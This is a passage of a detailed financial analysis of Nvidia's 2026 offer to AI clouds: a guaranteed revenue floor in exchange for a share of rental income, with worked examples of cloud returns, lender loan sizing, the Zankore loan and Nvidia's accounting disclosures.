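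- When P is higher than F, Nvidia receives s × (P − F).
- When P is equal to F or lower, Nvidia receives nothing.

Nishball and colleagues imagine a cloud that rents out GB300 chips for a year or less at a time. In the first year, its customers pay $6.75 per GPU-hour, the floor is $3.68 and Nvidia's percentage is 40%. Nvidia gets 40% of the $3.07 above the floor, or $1.23, which is about 18% of the rent. The cloud keeps the other $5.52. If Nvidia took 40% of the whole rent, it would get $2.70.

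The same formula gives the cloud (1 − s) × P + s × F, which in this example is 60% of the price plus 40% of the floor. A higher floor therefore earns the cloud more money even if it never needs the guarantee. Raising the floor by 50 cents would leave the cloud with another 20 cents per GPU-hour, because less of the rent would count as excess. Nishball and colleagues expect each cloud to negotiate its own floor and percentage, and the two have to be judged together. A cloud that gave Nvidia 50% of the excess would still keep $5.52 if it negotiated a floor of $4.29.

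Both the price and the floor fall as the chips age. Nishball and colleagues put Nvidia's average cut over the six years at about 18% too. With their average floor of $2.36, that implies an average rental price of about $4.30. If the price and the floor each fall by a steady percentage, both drop by a little under a fifth every year. By the sixth year customers would pay about $2.40, the floor would be about $1.35, and Nvidia would get a little over 40 cents per GPU-hour, roughly a third of what it got in the first year. (The yearly path is a reconstruction from the averages, so the real model may differ.)

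Under a long contract at a fixed price, the amount Nvidia gets per GPU-hour instead grows over time, because the floor keeps falling while the price does not. At $4.00 for all six years, roughly the going rate in mid-2026, Nvidia would get 13 cents per GPU-hour in the first year and more than $1 in the last. Sharon AI plans to sign customers for three to five years, so its payments to Nvidia may start small and grow.

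### Cheap rentals and unsold chips

The table applies the first-year floor of $3.68 and the 40% share to four situations. All figures are per GPU-hour, averaged over the supported chips and rounded to the nearest cent.

| Situation | Customers pay | Nvidia's share | Nvidia pays the cloud | The cloud ends up with | The cloud without the deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers rent every chip at $6.75 | $6.75 | $1.23 | $0 | $5.52 | $6.75 |
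| Customers rent every chip at $3.68 | $3.68 | $0 | $0 | $3.68 | $3.68 |
| Customers offer only $3.00, so the cloud leaves the chips to Nvidia | $0 | $0 | $3.68 | $3.68 | $3.00 |
| Customers rent half the chips at $6.75 and nobody wants the rest | $3.38 | $0.61 | $1.84 | $4.60 | $3.38 |

In the $3.00 case, Nvidia's share is zero, but what the cloud receives depends on how the guarantee works. In its quarterly report to regulators, NVIDIA (2026) describes the guarantee as an agreement to buy cloud services, which the clouds "can unilaterally stop providing to us" to sell to other customers at better rates. Nvidia is in effect the default customer, so a cloud has no reason to accept $3.00 from someone else when Nvidia has to pay $3.68, and it rents the chip to Nvidia.

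Nvidia's loss then depends on whether it has a use for the chip. If its engineers need the computing power, Nvidia loses 68 cents, because it paid $3.68 for what it could have rented for $3.00. If they do not need it and Nvidia cannot rent the chip to anyone else, it loses the full $3.68.

A cloud might also have already signed a customer at $3.00. Kress called Nvidia's promise a "minimum revenue guarantee", which could mean that Nvidia adds the missing 68 cents. But according to the quarterly report, Nvidia's commitment decreases as other customers use the capacity, which makes that reading less likely. By that description, Nvidia owes nothing for a chip that someone else is renting, however low the rent, and the cloud absorbs the shortfall.

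In the half-empty case, Nvidia collects $1.23 on each chip that customers rent and pays $3.68 on each chip that they don't, so the income from three rented chips roughly covers the payment on one unsold chip. If more than a quarter of the chips go unsold, Nvidia pays out more than it collects under the agreement, not counting its profit from selling the chips or any use it makes of the capacity. If less than a quarter go unsold, the cloud would have earned more without the deal, assuming it could have bought the chips at all.

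Nvidia bears the losses below the floor and shares the gains above it. The State of AI's *Nvidia to Take a Cut of Some Customers' Sales* (2026) likens the guarantee to a put option, a contract that lets its owner sell something at a fixed price even if the market price has fallen. The buyer of a put option normally pays for it upfront, but the cloud pays later, and only if its customers pay more than the floor. Because Nvidia covers the full shortfall on unsold chips but gets only a percentage of the excess, it needs periods above the floor to be much more common than periods below it.

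The formula also gives a cloud little reason to look for customers who would pay just over the floor. If a customer offers $3.80, the cloud keeps about $3.75, which is 7 cents more than Nvidia would have paid. Finding and supporting that customer could easily cost more than 7 cents, and a start-up is less certain to pay than Nvidia. The unpublished contracts may address this by requiring clouds to look for customers first.

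### The unpublished percentage

The 40% is an assumption that Nishball and colleagues use to show how the calculation works, and they do not attribute it to any contract. TNW's *Nvidia has paused parts of the revenue-sharing programme it launched in July* (2026) noted at the end of August that the percentages "have never been disclosed".

PYMNTS's *Nvidia Pulls Back on AI Cloud Financing Plan as Antitrust Questions Mount* (2026) later reported a higher share, saying that under the initial proposal Nvidia could receive 50% of revenue above a specified threshold. PYMNTS took the figure from BigGo Finance, which drew on media reports and unnamed sources. The figure fits the structure Kress described and, unlike the 40%, is a claim about a real proposal, but it may describe an opening offer that the clouds bargained down. At 50%, Nvidia would get $1.54 of the $6.75 rent, or 23%, and the cloud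 would keep $5.21.

The percentage may also change over time. The State of AI relays a report from The Information that Nvidia's cut "tapers over the life of the contract", which seems to mean that the percentage itself falls. In that case the two figures could be compatible, since a share that started at 50% and fell in equal steps to 30% in the sixth year would average 40%. The report could also mean only that Nvidia gets fewer dollars as rental prices fall, which happens in the example from Nishball and colleagues even at a constant 40%.

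If the percentage fell over time, clouds with long fixed-price contracts would benefit most, because the decline would offset the growth in Nvidia's share as the floor comes down. For a cloud that relies on short rentals, most of the excess comes in the early years, when the percentage would be highest.

### What the cloud earns on its investment

Nishball and colleagues also modelled the cloud's return on the whole project as an internal rate of return, which is roughly the yearly interest that money earns while it is tied up in the project.

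| Who rents the chips | Floor and revenue share? | Modelled return per year |
|---|---|---|
| Customers on contracts of a year or less | Yes | 25.4% |
| The same customers at the same prices | No | 40.7% |
| Nvidia, at the floor price | Yes | About zero, or slightly negative |

The first two results depend on the cloud renting its GB300 chips for $6.75 in the first year and gradually less after that. If prices fall at the steady rate worked out above, almost half of the six years' rent arrives in the first two years, so the returns depend heavily on what customers pay early on and on whether the cluster opens on time. The 25.4% would be higher if short-term prices held up better than Nishball and colleagues assumed, as they point out, and lower if prices fell faster.

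The model's average floor is close to Sharon AI's. A cloud that negotiated a higher floor would do better in both cases that include Nvidia's guarantee.

The near-zero return at the floor price appears to be intentional. According to Nishball and colleagues, a cloud relying on the guarantee could still make its debt payments. After six years, its shareholders would at best get back roughly what they put in. A floor that paid them a good profit would remove most of the pressure to find customers.

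For most clouds in the programme, the 40.7% is hypothetical because, as Nishball and colleagues put it, "without the backstop, there would be no cluster". The gap between 40.7% and 25.4%, which looks like a very high price for a guarantee that the cloud hopes never to use, is therefore not a price that most of them actually pay.

A cloud might instead find a lender that requires no guarantee but charges a higher interest rate. The cloud would still carry all the risk of falling prices. In a separate calculation, Nishball and colleagues found that raising a cloud's cost of borrowing from 5.62% to 10% cut its pre-tax profit margin from 14.8% to 5.4%.

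The loan also lets a cloud build more. Without a loan, shareholders with $100 million could pay for a $100 million cluster, and a 40.7% return would be about $41 million in the first year. If a lender covered three quarters of the cost, they could build a $400 million cluster. A 25.4% return on that would be about $102 million, leaving $78 million after $24 million in interest (8% on the $300 million loan). This comparison is crude because it treats the modelled figures as simple yearly returns before interest, but it shows why shareholders might prefer the lower percentage.

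The guarantee also makes the cloud's revenue more predictable. If half the chips in the first-year example went unsold, the cloud would earn $4.60 per GPU-hour with Nvidia's help and $3.38 without it. That difference could bankrupt a cloud with a large loan. For a cloud that is confident of filling its data centre and can borrow without Nvidia's help, the revenue share is mostly a cost.

### How the contract might count revenue

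The formula covers one chip for one hour. Nvidia has not published the rules for applying it to a contract for thousands of chips over several years.

One gap is whether Nvidia compares revenue with the floor chip by chip or for all the supported capacity together. In the half-empty case, customers pay $6.75 for half the chips and nothing for the rest, an average of $3.38. That average is below the $3.68 floor, although the rented chips are well above it. The cloud's income depends on the method:

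| Method | The cloud's income per GPU-hour |
|---|---|
| Nvidia pays for each unsold chip, and takes its share only if customers' total payments exceed the total floor | $5.21 |
| Nvidia pays for each unsold chip, and takes its share on each rented chip | $4.60 |
| Nvidia only tops up customers' total payments to the total floor | $3.68 |

For 40,000 chips, the cloud would be about $540 million a year better off under the method that favors it most than under the one that favors it least. The third method, a top-up, looks the least likely. It would depend on how much customers paid as well as how much capacity they used, whereas Nvidia's quarterly report describes a commitment to buy capacity, which shrinks as customers take up that capacity. Nvidia's published wording doesn't help to choose between the other two.

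Nvidia's share can also depend on the length of the accounting period. If customers rented every chip for six months and none for the next six, a monthly test would give Nvidia its share for the first six months, while a yearly test might give it nothing. Nishball and colleagues apply the rule "in any given year", which suggests a yearly test, but they are describing their own model, not a contract.

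Prepayments make the period matter even more. Suppose a customer pays for three years in advance at $4.00 per GPU-hour, and the floor stays at $3.68 throughout. If the contract spreads the payment over the three years, Nvidia gets 13 cents per GPU-hour each year. If it counts all the cash when it arrives, first-year revenue is $12.00 per GPU-hour, and Nvidia gets $3.33 of that. "Revenue" normally means payments that a company has earned by delivering the service, which favours spreading the payment out.

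Kress said Nvidia's commitment covers "a portion of the facility's capacity". A cloud with supported and unsupported chips in one building could put its best-paying customers on the unsupported ones and keep all their rent. To prevent this, Nvidia would have to specify which machines count, or take its share from an average across the building.

Neither Nvidia's July announcement nor Kress mentioned deducting costs before Nvidia takes its share, so costs are a smaller uncertainty. The contract would still have to define revenue. If a customer pays $6.75 for a chip and 50 cents for storage, counting the storage fee as revenue would give Nvidia an extra 20 cents at a 40% share. Refunds for outages would reduce Nvidia's income if the contract lets the cloud subtract them from revenue.

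The July announcement also calls Nvidia's income "usage-linked", which is slightly misleading because Nvidia presumably also takes a share of what take-or-pay customers pay for idle chips.

In August Nvidia added a condition it had not mentioned before. Its *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results* states that Nvidia will share in the revenue from the clouds' third-party customers "if certain criteria are met", but does not list the criteria. The simplest interpretation is that revenue must exceed the floor, which is how Kress explained the share to investors at the time.

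But Nvidia may have agreed to other conditions. Lenders might have insisted that a cloud be up to date on its loan payments before Nvidia receives anything, or the share might begin only after a cluster has been running for a set period. Either condition would make the early years easier for the cloud, because until it was met, s in the formula would be zero and the cloud would keep all of its rent, even at $6.75.

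### Selling tokens instead of chip time

A cloud can rent out its chips by the hour, or it can run AI models on them itself and charge customers per token. Nvidia has not explained whether it would take a share of the per-token income, and its descriptions suggest different answers.

The July announcement describes the clouds as selling "NVIDIA-powered cloud services" and gives Nvidia a share of the cloud revenue on the supported capacity. Access to an AI model is a cloud service, so token sales would seem to count. The CFO commentary refers to revenue from third-party customers, which could also include token sales. On the earnings call, Kress used a narrower phrase, "rental revenue". Newtalk's *營收分成引疑慮 傳輝達暫停AI雲端融資計畫部分交易* (2026), a Chinese-language account of Wall Street Journal reporting, likewise describes Nvidia as taking part of the revenue when customers rent the chips.

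Nvidia could get much more if token revenue counted. Suppose a chip that would rent for $6.75 an hour brings in $10.00 an hour when the cloud uses it to sell tokens. With the same floor and a 40% share, Nvidia would get $2.53 an hour from the token revenue, compared with $1.23 from the rental. The cloud has to pay for its software and engineers out of the extra $3.25, and Nvidia would take $1.30 of that without contributing to either.

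If token revenue didn't count, a cloud that used all its supported chips for its own token service would have no rental revenue to share, and Nvidia would get nothing however much the chips earned. Even if token sales did count, the cloud could set up a sister company, rent the chips to it for $3.68 and let it sell the tokens. A contract could avoid both problems by treating the cloud's own token business as a customer that pays the market rent. Nvidia would then get $1.23 in this example, and the cloud would keep whatever its software added.

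These questions don't arise when an independent inference company rents the chips and sells the tokens, because the cloud's revenue is then the rent. Sharon AI has described this arrangement for most of its Melbourne capacity, and Nishball and colleagues expect Firmus to offer rentals of many lengths in Batam. The treatment of tokens will matter more if Nvidia signs up clouds that mainly sell access to models.

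## July 2026: what the credit support means to a lender

A bank that lends to a small AI cloud normally has to judge whether the cloud will keep finding customers until it has repaid the loan. Under Nvidia's offer, the bank can assume that Nvidia will be the customer if nobody else is. Nishball and colleagues report that Nvidia typically commits for six years, at prices agreed in advance. Lenders start from the template they already use for hyperscalers' contracts and replace the hyperscaler's credit rating with Nvidia's.

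That rating was AA from S&P and Aa2 from Moody's in July, each the third-highest grade on the agency's scale. After Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, left and then returned, S&P warned on 25 November of a likely downgrade, according to trend's *S&P droht Nvidia nach Führungswirren mit Herabstufung* (2026). S&P expected to cut the rating by one step at most, unless investigations or new revelations hurt the business. A one-step cut would leave Nvidia far above the lowest investment-grade rating, so lenders could still count on its promise, though they might charge a little more.

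### How the promise differs from other support

Nvidia is not guaranteeing the cloud's debt, although early press reports, including Chen's for DigiTimes, called its promise a financial guarantee. Under a debt guarantee, Nvidia would owe the bank whatever the cloud failed to repay, usually regardless of the reason. In October, *Huang told Nscale to ‘try less sleep’* (Dina, 2026) reported that Nvidia was in talks to provide such a guarantee for billions of dollars of debt for a data centre that Nscale, another AI cloud, is developing for Anthropic.

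Under the revenue-sharing offer, Nvidia owes the cloud money for computing capacity. If the cloud has no working chips to offer, Nvidia probably owes it nothing, but the cloud still owes the bank.

Kress told investors that Nvidia isn't lending its own money. If the cloud company fails, the bank loses what it lent, and Nvidia keeps what it earned from selling the chips.

An equity stake would help the bank differently, because the cloud never has to repay shareholders' money, and shareholders lose it before the bank loses anything. But owning shares does not oblige Nvidia to put in more when the cloud runs short. For example, Nvidia has invested in Firmus, and that investment gives a bank lending to Firmus no claim on Nvidia.

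Nvidia's payments go to the cloud, so a bank that lends to the cloud needs a way to make sure the money reaches it. *Keep the “Infra” in AI Infra* (2026), an analysis by the law firm BCLP, lists clear rights over the revenue account, the collateral and the main contracts. A bank would probably want Nvidia to pay into an account the bank controls, and to sign a direct agreement with the bank so that another operator could take over from a failing cloud without losing Nvidia's support. None of the published descriptions of the offer mentions these rights.

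### How a bank sizes the loan

Nishball and colleagues describe two ratios. The more important is the debt service coverage ratio, which is the project's cash flow in a period divided by the interest and principal due in that period. Banks calculate it as if the cloud had no other customers and Nvidia were paying the floor price for all the supported capacity. They want a ratio of at least 1.3, particularly in the first few years. This requirement usually produces a loan-to-value ratio of 70% to 80%, meaning the loan pays for that share of the cluster and shareholders pay for the rest.

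SemiAnalysis advises these lenders, so it sees how they work, but it also profits if more of them decide to lend.

Suppose a cloud has 10,000 chips and a first-year floor of $3.68 per GPU-hour. If Nvidia took every hour, it would pay $322 million that year. Assuming the building, power, staff and repairs cost $0.85 per GPU-hour, the cloud would spend $74 million on them and have $248 million left. Dividing that by 1.3 gives a maximum debt payment of $191 million.

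The $0.85 is not a published figure, but together with a cost of about $80,000 per chip for the whole cluster, it roughly reproduces all three returns that Nishball and colleagues modelled (25.4%, 40.7% and about zero).

The floor then falls. The table uses a steady decline that matches their six-year average of $2.36, and keeps the operating cost constant.

| Year | Floor per GPU-hour | Nvidia pays | Left after operating costs | Largest debt payment |
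|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3.68 | $322 million | $248 million | $191 million |
| 2 | $3.01 | $264 million | $189 million | $146 million |
| 3 | $2.46 | $216 million | $141 million | $109 million |
| 4 | $2.01 | $176 million | $102 million | $78 million |
| 5 | $1.65 | $144 million | $70 million | $54 million |
| 6 | $1.35 | $118 million | $44 million | $34 million |

The payments total about $610 million. At 8% interest, they would repay a loan of about $500 million, or 63% of the cost of an $800 million cluster.

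That is below the usual 70% to 80%, but this floor is at the low end of what Nishball and colleagues expect clouds to negotiate. On the same assumptions, an average floor of $2.54 would support a 70% loan, and $2.78 an 80% loan. A bank could also accept a ratio below 1.3 in the later years. If a cloud is short of equity, raising its average floor from $2.54 to $2.78 would save its shareholders from having to find another $80 million.

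The result also depends on what the cluster costs. The $80,000 per chip is much more than the $45,000 estimated earlier for Melbourne, although the Melbourne estimate covered only Nvidia's equipment. If the whole cluster cost $45,000 per chip, or $450 million, the coverage test would allow a loan larger than the cluster's full cost. The bank would then use the loan-to-value ratio to cap the loan at about $360 million, so that shareholders still had money at risk.

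### Why the cloud has to repay early

A loan with equal yearly payments, like a typical mortgage, would fit this floor badly. On a six-year, $500 million loan at 8%, the cloud would owe about $109 million a year. It would have more than twice that in the first year, but in the fourth year, with Nvidia as its only customer, it would have $102 million and could not make the full payment.

The bank would therefore want payments that fall along with the floor. On the schedule in the table, the cloud repays in the first two years more than half of what it borrowed. This protects the bank against later falls in the value of the chips, but it takes cash from a young company when it wants to expand.

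Chip loans are normally repaid before the borrower has finished writing off the cost of the chips. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *What Closed, and What Is Still Waiting*, found that the recent loans that CoreWeave itself guarantees are repaid over about four and a half years, while CoreWeave spreads the cost of its equipment over six years in its accounts.

Shareholders have much less protection than the bank. In the example, they put in about $300 million. If Nvidia were the only customer for all six years, the bank would get back its $500 million plus interest, but shareholders would get back only about $183 million. They would lose more than a third of their money, not counting whatever the chips might sell for at the end.

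### What the loans cost

In July 2026, two of CoreWeave's debts showed the range of borrowing rates. One was an $8.5 billion loan backed by its contract with Meta. Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Raises $8.5 Billion GPU Loan Backed by Meta Deal* (2026) put Meta's commitments at $19 billion or more, over twice the loan. Nishball and colleagues report that CoreWeave paid about 5.9% on the fixed-rate part. Meta would have paid about 5.0% to borrow for five years, so lenders charged roughly 0.9 percentage points for the risk that CoreWeave would build or run the cluster badly.

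The other was CoreWeave's unsecured bonds, which yielded about 10%. Nishball and colleagues expected the first loans with Nvidia's floor to cost something in between.

The difference matters because clouds borrow most of the price of their chips. Nishball and colleagues modelled a fall in profit margin from 14.8% to 5.4%, which works out at about two points for each extra percentage point of interest. A higher rate has less effect on how much the cloud can borrow. In the 10,000-chip example, the loan shrinks only from about $527 million at 6% to $481 million at 10%, because the cloud repays so much of it early.

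Several loans from 2026 show how lenders price the contract behind the chips. Most have floating rates, quoted as a margin over SOFR, the benchmark for dollar loans. The last column adds each margin to a SOFR of about 3.65%, inferred from Nishball and colleagues' July figures.

| Borrower | Amount | What lenders rely on | Price | Approximate rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave, March | $8.5 billion | Meta's contract | SOFR + 2.25% | 5.9% |
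| Nebius, July | $775 million | Installed chips and customer contracts | SOFR + 2.50% | 6.2% |
| Lambda, August | $926 million | An investment-grade customer's contract | SOFR + 3.00% | 6.7% |
| Zankore, September | Up to $3.1 billion | Nvidia's promise to buy unsold capacity | SOFR + 3.30% | 7.0% |
| Sharon AI, October | $356 million | Chips | Fixed | 9.95% |

The Nebius terms come from Stanciuc's *Nebius raised $775 million by borrowing against its GPUs* (2026), and the Lambda terms come from Pulse 2.0's *Lambda Secures $926 Million GPU Term Loan With Baa2 Investment-Grade Rating*. Both companies are AI clouds, and neither loan relies on Nvidia's offer.

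These rates leave out fees, which can be large. Cape Fear Advisors took the effective rates from CoreWeave's latest quarterly report. The loan against Meta's contract cost 7%, and the loans that CoreWeave guarantees itself cost 9% to 11%, apart from an older one at 15%. *How the GPU Became Collateral* (2026), by the venture capital firm Wing VC, shows the same pattern. With broadly the same hardware, CoreWeave can borrow at 2.25 points over the benchmark against a hyperscaler's contract and at 4.5 to 5.5 points over it against contracts with weaker customers.

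Zankore's loan costs slightly more than Lambda's, even though it is supported by a promise from Nvidia, whose credit rating is much stronger than that of many investment-grade companies. This is probably partly because Zankore is a new company with no record of running a data centre. Lenders may also see Nvidia's promise, which takes effect only when other customers are missing, as less certain than a contract with a customer who has already agreed to take the chips.

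### Risks that stay with the bank

Nvidia's promise addresses the risk that customers won't want the chips or will pay only a low price for them. Parametrix's *Who backstops the backstop?* points out that the promise does not cover failures of the power, cooling and networking that the revenue depends on. Parametrix sells insurance for such failures, so it has a reason to stress the gap, but take-or-pay customers generally do not have to pay for capacity that a supplier fails to deliver.

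The 1.3 ratio gives the bank some protection if the cloud operates poorly, but that protection shrinks over time. In the first year of the example, revenue could fall by about 18% before the cloud missed a debt payment. In the sixth year, a fall of less than 9% would cause a missed payment, because operating costs stay the same while the floor drops. The machines will also be oldest then and most likely to break down.

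Late construction could do more damage. If the six years and the declining prices start on a fixed date, a cloud that opens six months late loses half of the most valuable year, or about $161 million in the example. If they start when the chips go into service, the cloud still gets all six years, and its main loss is the interest it pays while waiting. Manning's remark that Sharon AI's floor covers the first six years of the deployed hardware suggests that its contract starts when the chips go into service.

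Nvidia puts similar conditions on some of its other support. Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026) reports that Nvidia's $105 billion guarantee for an OpenAI campus in Ohio applies only once financing, land, power and the purchase of computing equipment are under way. A condition like this in a cloud's contract would leave the bank with most of the risk during construction.

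The bank also has to watch what the cloud charges its other customers. Nvidia's commitment shrinks as they take capacity, so a cloud that rented chips to a start-up below the floor price would bring in less than the bank had assumed. A bank could forbid such contracts. It would also want to know how quickly Nvidia has to step in when a customer leaves or stops paying, because the cloud earns nothing from chips that sit idle during a three-month notice period.

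The agreement guarantees income only for the capacity it covers, and only through the sixth year. A bank that lent for eight years would therefore have to predict what six-year-old chips will rent for. Lenders can avoid this by making loans that end when the guarantee does, which Nishball and colleagues expect them to do. Loans for buildings and power equipment usually run much longer, a problem that Nvidia's separate guarantees of data-centre leases partly address.

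A cloud may have other creditors. Sharon AI, for example, owes $700 million on convertible notes that mature in 2032, according to Davis Polk's *SharonAI $1.6 billion private placement financing*. Nvidia's floor in Melbourne should run into 2033. A bank lending for Melbourne would want to keep the income from the chips there in a separate company, so that the noteholders couldn't claim it.

### Zankore's $3.1 billion loan

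Zankore, an AI cloud in Indonesia, is the clearest example of banks relying on the floor when they lend. Two telecoms companies, Ooredoo Group and Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, launched it with Nvidia and Nokia in August 2026. In September it announced a loan of up to $3.1 billion to buy and install Nvidia chips. Its statement, published in TelecomTV's *Zankore expands Southeast Asia’s AI compute infrastructure with NVIDIA*, describes the same "revenue-sharing and credit-support model" that Sharon AI and Firmus use.

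Citi, ING, Natixis, Qatar National Bank and United Overseas Bank underwrote the loan, which means they committed to provide the money themselves and planned to sell parts of the loan to other lenders afterwards. Mayer Brown (2026), the law firm that advised the banks, describes it as a senior loan, which normally ranks ahead of the company's other debts.

Neither announcement explained how Nvidia's support worked. *Banks Balk at $3.1 Billion Nvidia-Backed AI Chip Loan as Syndication Stalls* (Faisal, 2026) relays the details from a December Bloomberg report. The loan lasts five years, and Nvidia had agreed to a six-year contract to buy any capacity that Zankore could not sell, up to 100 megawatts. That leaves a year of promised income after the last loan payment as a reserve. Zankore wants about 200 megawatts in the first half of 2027, and Nvidia's commitment would not cover anything beyond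 the first 100 under these terms.

The loan is close to the size the method above would predict. If Zankore fits as many chips into each megawatt as Sharon AI plans to, 100 megawatts would hold about 55,600 chips. The loan would then be about $56,000 per chip, or 70% of the $80,000 cluster cost per chip used in the example. Repaying it within five years at 7%, with a coverage ratio of 1.3 throughout, would require an average floor of about $2.57 over the six-year contract. Zankore may be buying a newer and more expensive chip, which would change both figures.

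Shareholders are also investing a substantial amount. Baker McKenzie's *Ooredoo invests in Zankore* (2026) reports that Ooredoo will commit about $800 million for 49% of the company. If the other shareholders paid in proportion, they and Ooredoo would provide about $1.6 billion, and the loan would be roughly two thirds of the total funding. If only Ooredoo paid cash, the loan would be nearly 80%.

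According to Faisal, the five banks missed their target of selling parts of the loan by the end of October, and the sale was still incomplete in December. One reason is a new US export rule, which requires a licence for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia. Another is that Zankore had not approved the financial model that other lenders need before they can decide, which presumably includes the coverage calculation. The third is that Nvidia and Zankore had not settled the final terms of the promise, according to Hindustan Times' *$3.1 billion AI chip loan backed by Nvidia stalls amid scrutiny* (2026).

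Neither Sharon AI nor Firmus has announced a loan that clearly relies on the floor. Sina Finance did not connect Sharon AI's October loan to Nvidia's promise. Firmus has a $10 billion facility led by the investment firm Blackstone, but Nishball and colleagues link it to a project in Melbourne, not to the Batam campus that Nvidia supports. Nishball and colleagues wrote in July that many other clouds had agreements with Nvidia that were not yet public, so there may be undisclosed loans on better terms.

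## August 2026: what Nvidia told investors about its income and its risk

Nvidia gave its fullest account of the offer on 26 August 2026, when it published its results for the three months to 26 July. Kress described the terms to investors, and Nvidia disclosed in its quarterly report that it had promised to buy $36 billion of computing capacity from AI clouds. Nvidia introduced the offer during that quarter, so it made all of these commitments within a few months.

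### What Kress told investors

On Nvidia's earnings call, Kress confirmed that the company makes a take-or-pay commitment on part of a data centre, which sets a revenue floor, and takes a share of the cloud's revenue above that floor. She said the guarantee "gives lenders the confidence to underwrite the project", but did not say how many clouds had signed.

Kress said the offer could bring in "billions in revenue over the medium to long term". The agreements Nvidia had already signed might be enough to produce that revenue. In the example from Nishball and colleagues, Nvidia's share averages about 78 cents per GPU-hour, roughly a third of the average floor of $2.36. If customers rent every chip at the prices in that example, a third of $36 billion would give Nvidia about $12 billion over six years, or $2 billion a year.

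That is about half a percent of Nvidia's current sales, which were $96.2 billion in the July quarter alone. But nearly all of it would be profit, because the cloud company pays for the building, power and staff.

None of the eight analysts who asked questions on the call asked about the offer. Vivek Arya of Bank of America came closest. He had added up the commitments and guarantees in Nvidia's written commentary to about $500 billion, and asked whether more were coming and how much cash they would take in fiscal 2028 (February 2027 to January 2028). Huang talked about the AI laboratories and said his only regret was not investing "more and sooner". Kress said the commitments to suppliers were essential for building Nvidia's products and that the biggest parts fall in the first three years. Neither gave a cash figure or set a limit on further support.

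### How Nvidia records the sale, the share and the promise

Nvidia records the hardware sale as ordinary revenue. It says in its quarterly report that customers generally have to pay shortly after delivery, though some investment-grade customers get 90 days to a year.

Nvidia also expects to count its share of the clouds' income as revenue, but it reported no such revenue for the July quarter. It wrote only that the share "may contribute to revenue in the future".

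Nvidia discloses its promise to buy capacity in the notes to its accounts, in a table of future commitments. It does not list the promise as a debt, which is normal for a contract to buy services that nobody has delivered yet. By contrast, its guarantees of data-centre leases are credit derivatives, meaning contracts whose value depends on the risk that someone else will default, and Nvidia has to keep updating their value in its accounts. The $36 billion capacity promise is not on its list of derivatives, so if rental prices collapsed, Nvidia's profits might show no damage until it had to start paying for empty capacity.

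When Nvidia pays, the accounting will probably depend on how it uses the chips. The payments should count as research spending if its own engineers use the chips, and as a cost of the rental revenue if it rents them to someone else.

A floor well above market prices could also complicate Nvidia's accounting. Under US accounting rules, a company that buys a service from a customer can treat the payment as an ordinary purchase only up to the service's fair value, and must subtract any excess from its sales revenue. Nvidia has not explained how it would apply this rule to the clouds, and it reported no material change in its accounting policies when it introduced the offer.

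### What the $36 billion covers

Nvidia also reports $29 billion of cloud service agreements, which, like the $36 billion, are commitments to pay for computing capacity. Nvidia wants the $29 billion of capacity for its own work on open AI models and self-driving software, while it hopes other customers will take the $36 billion. It lists the two amounts in separate tables, so they don't overlap, and they total $65 billion.

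The two commitments could still affect each other, because the $36 billion also shrinks when Nvidia uses the clouds' capacity for its own research. The cloud service agreements fall from $8 billion in fiscal 2028 to $4 billion in fiscal 2031. If Nvidia still needed $8 billion of computing in fiscal 2031, and chips about three years old were still good enough for its engineers, it could get the other $4 billion from clouds that had failed to find customers. That would use up two thirds of the $6 billion it has promised them for that year.

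The payment schedule also offers a clue about whether the floor falls as the chips age. Nishball and colleagues assumed that it does, but neither Nvidia nor its partners had confirmed this. The table compares Nvidia's schedule with two simple models, both of which assume six-year agreements that start, on average, in early June 2027. The floor falls by about 18% a year in one model, as in the example from Nishball and colleagues, and stays level in the other.

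| Fiscal year | Nvidia's schedule | Falling floor | Level floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | $6 billion | $6.1 billion | $3.9 billion |
| 2029 | $8 billion | $8.2 billion | $6.0 billion |
| 2030 | $7 billion | $6.7 billion | $6.0 billion |
| 2031 | $6 billion | $5.5 billion | $6.0 billion |
| 2032 and later | $9 billion | $9.4 billion | $14.1 billion |

The falling floor matches the rounded figure for every year. Payments drop from $8 billion to $6 billion while the agreements are still running. A level floor could produce that drop if the agreements covered less capacity each year, but a falling floor seems the more natural explanation. The start date also fits Sharon AI's plan to install its chips in the first half of 2027.

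Nvidia does not name the clouds behind the $36 billion. Sharon AI's $4.88 billion would be about 14% of it. If Firmus had the same floor per chip, its 170,000 chips would account for another $20.7 billion, leaving roughly $10 billion for clouds that had not yet announced a deal. A higher floor for Firmus's newer chips would leave less.

The total probably excludes Zankore, because it launched in August. Its 100 megawatts could add about $7.5 billion at the $2.57 floor estimated from its loan. The total probably also excludes Nvidia's 2025 promise to CoreWeave, because that promise predates the new model.

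### Why the promise is a ceiling

At Kress's figure of $25 billion per gigawatt, Nvidia's sales to Sharon AI for Melbourne would be about $1.8 billion. Nvidia has promised up to $4.88 billion, 2.7 times that amount, in return for those sales and a share of later revenue.

The comparison makes the deal look worse than it is. The $4.88 billion would pay for six years of computing, including the chips, building, electricity and staff. Nvidia would owe all of it only if nobody else rented any of the chips during that time, and it would then have 40,000 chips to use or rent out.

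The table shows how much Nvidia might gain or lose on the deal, depending on how much of the capacity goes unsold. It assumes a gross profit of $1.35 billion on the hardware, based on Nvidia's company-wide gross margin of 75%, and leaves out the revenue share. The last column assumes that Nvidia recovers half of what it pays by using the capacity or renting it out.

| Capacity without a customer | Nvidia pays | Result if the capacity is useless to Nvidia | Result if Nvidia recovers half |
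|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | +$1.35 billion | +$1.35 billion |
| 10% | $0.49 billion | +$0.86 billion | +$1.11 billion |
| 25% | $1.22 billion | +$0.13 billion | +$0.74 billion |
| 50% | $2.44 billion | −$1.09 billion | +$0.13 billion |
| 100% | $4.88 billion | −$3.53 billion | −$1.09 billion |

If Nvidia had no use for the unsold capacity, it would lose its profit on the hardware once about 28% went unsold. With the revenue share included, at the prices that Nishball and colleagues assumed, that figure would rise to about 46%. But so many empty chips would probably push rental prices down, so the true figure should be between the two. The loss would also depend on when the capacity was empty. If Sharon AI's floor falls at the rate in the schedule above, a completely empty first year would cost Nvidia about $1.27 billion, and an empty sixth year about $0.46 billion.

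Nvidia also gains less from the deal than the $1.35 billion. Kress said that Nvidia cannot make enough chips to meet demand, so it could probably have sold many of these chips to other customers. In that case, its gain is the revenue share and a customer that is not a hyperscaler, and the hardware profit does little to compensate it for the risk.

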